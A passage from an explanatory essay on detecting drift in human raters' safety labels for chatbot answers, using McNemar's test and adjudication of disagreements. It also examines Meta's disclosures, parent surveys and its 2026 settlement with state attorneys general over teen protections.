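| Disrespectful | 24 | 76 |

Raters changed 32 labels, 24 towards lenient and 8 towards strict. The total is not a concern, because two raters in this project disagree about 15% of answers anyway, which would be 30 in 200. What matters is that three-quarters of the changes went in the same direction. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no judgements, ignores the labels that stayed the same and compares the two kinds of change:

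chi-squared = (24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8

The net shift is 16 answers out of 200, or eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points. If the standard had not moved, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 100 tests.

A developer that runs this test every month with the usual threshold of one in 20 (a chi-squared of 3.84) has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A threshold of one in 100 (6.63) reduces that to 11%, and a result of 8 still exceeds it. The developer should always compare the new labels with the original ones. If it compared them with last month's, a standard that slipped by two points a month might never trigger an alarm.

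The developer should check who made the changes before blaming the whole team. If one rater made 15 of the 24, she may have misread the guidelines. If the changes came from many raters, the developer should keep the about 80,000 labels made since the last good test out of training until it knows what happened.

A month with almost no changed labels is a warning sign. If raters changed only three out of 200, they probably recognised the stored answers.

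At 85% agreement, raters disagree on 300 of the double-rated answers each week. If an adjudicator spends six minutes on each, settling them takes 30 hours. But the other 18,000 answers have only one rating each, and a second rater would have disagreed about roughly 2,700 of them, so finding out what raters disagree about matters more than correcting 300 labels.

Suppose 40 of the splits involve jokes that users made about themselves. In one, a woman having chemotherapy joked about her hair falling out, and the chatbot joked back. One rater found the reply friendly and the other found it cruel. The adjudicators rule that a chatbot may join in when users joke about themselves, but may not take the joke further. If the same kind of split is just as common a month later, either the ruling was unclear or it never reached the raters.

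**Publishing the change.** The developer adds the ruling to the guidelines with the date, the old and new wording, the example and the reason. It stores each label with the version of the guidelines in force at the time, so it can find older labels on such jokes and have raters judge those answers again. It must also update any anchor items that the ruling affects, or the deliberate change would show up as drift in the next anchor test.

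If adjudicators settle cases every week but the list of changes stays empty for months, the real standard is drifting into unwritten custom, as it did at the early British board.

Together, these checks add about 2,750 judgements a week, or 14% more work, though an auditor's or adjudicator's judgement will cost more than a rater's. The checks cover only the labels, and a model can learn the wrong lesson from accurate labels, so the developer still has to test each new version on requests that were not in the training data.

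### What Meta discloses

According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), parents around the world gave more than three million ratings of real Instagram content, which Meta used to refine its guidelines. This is far more ratings than the British or Australian film consultations collected. In September 2025, Meta also had parents in the United States and Britain review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers. It reported that most parents considered fewer than 2% of the posts inappropriate.

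Meta presents this as evidence that its changes made parents more comfortable, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison and doesn't say how many posts or parents were in that review. Because the figure counts only posts that a majority objected to, it could hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose parents review 100 posts. 60% of parents object to one post, 40% object to each of another 30, and nobody objects to the rest. A majority objects to only 1% of the posts, but the average parent objects to about 13%.

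Meta plans to repeat the surveys regularly, which could show whether parents still agree with its limits. It is also testing a way for parents to flag posts they think teenagers should not see. Meta reviews those posts and tells the parent the outcome, so the process works a little like an appeal. However, parents can only ask for more to be hidden, so the process is biased towards stricter limits, unlike distributors' appeals, which are biased towards looser ones.

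These figures are all for posts. The announcement also compares AI chats with films but gives no figures for chats, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot's answers to teenagers met the standard, or how often two parents would agree that they did.

Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Fortune (2025) that Meta's announcements were meant to forestall legislation and reassure parents. Even if he is right about the motive, the settings may work well, but outsiders would need test results to know.

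A court settlement may produce some, though perhaps not in public. In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories over harm to young users. It agreed to keep the 13+ content settings, and most of the terms last ten years, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The list of protections in that document covers Instagram and Facebook but doesn't mention AI chats.

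*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a committee of attorneys general will choose an independent auditor, who can see raw data and internal documents. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data.

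Australia's government was more open about Netflix's tool and published the results title by title. An AI developer could do the same without exposing anybody's private conversations if it wrote test requests and published the model's answers next to the labels its raters and auditors gave them. OpenAI already publishes its Model Spec, so outsiders can argue about the standard, and results like these would let them also argue about how well people and graders apply it.
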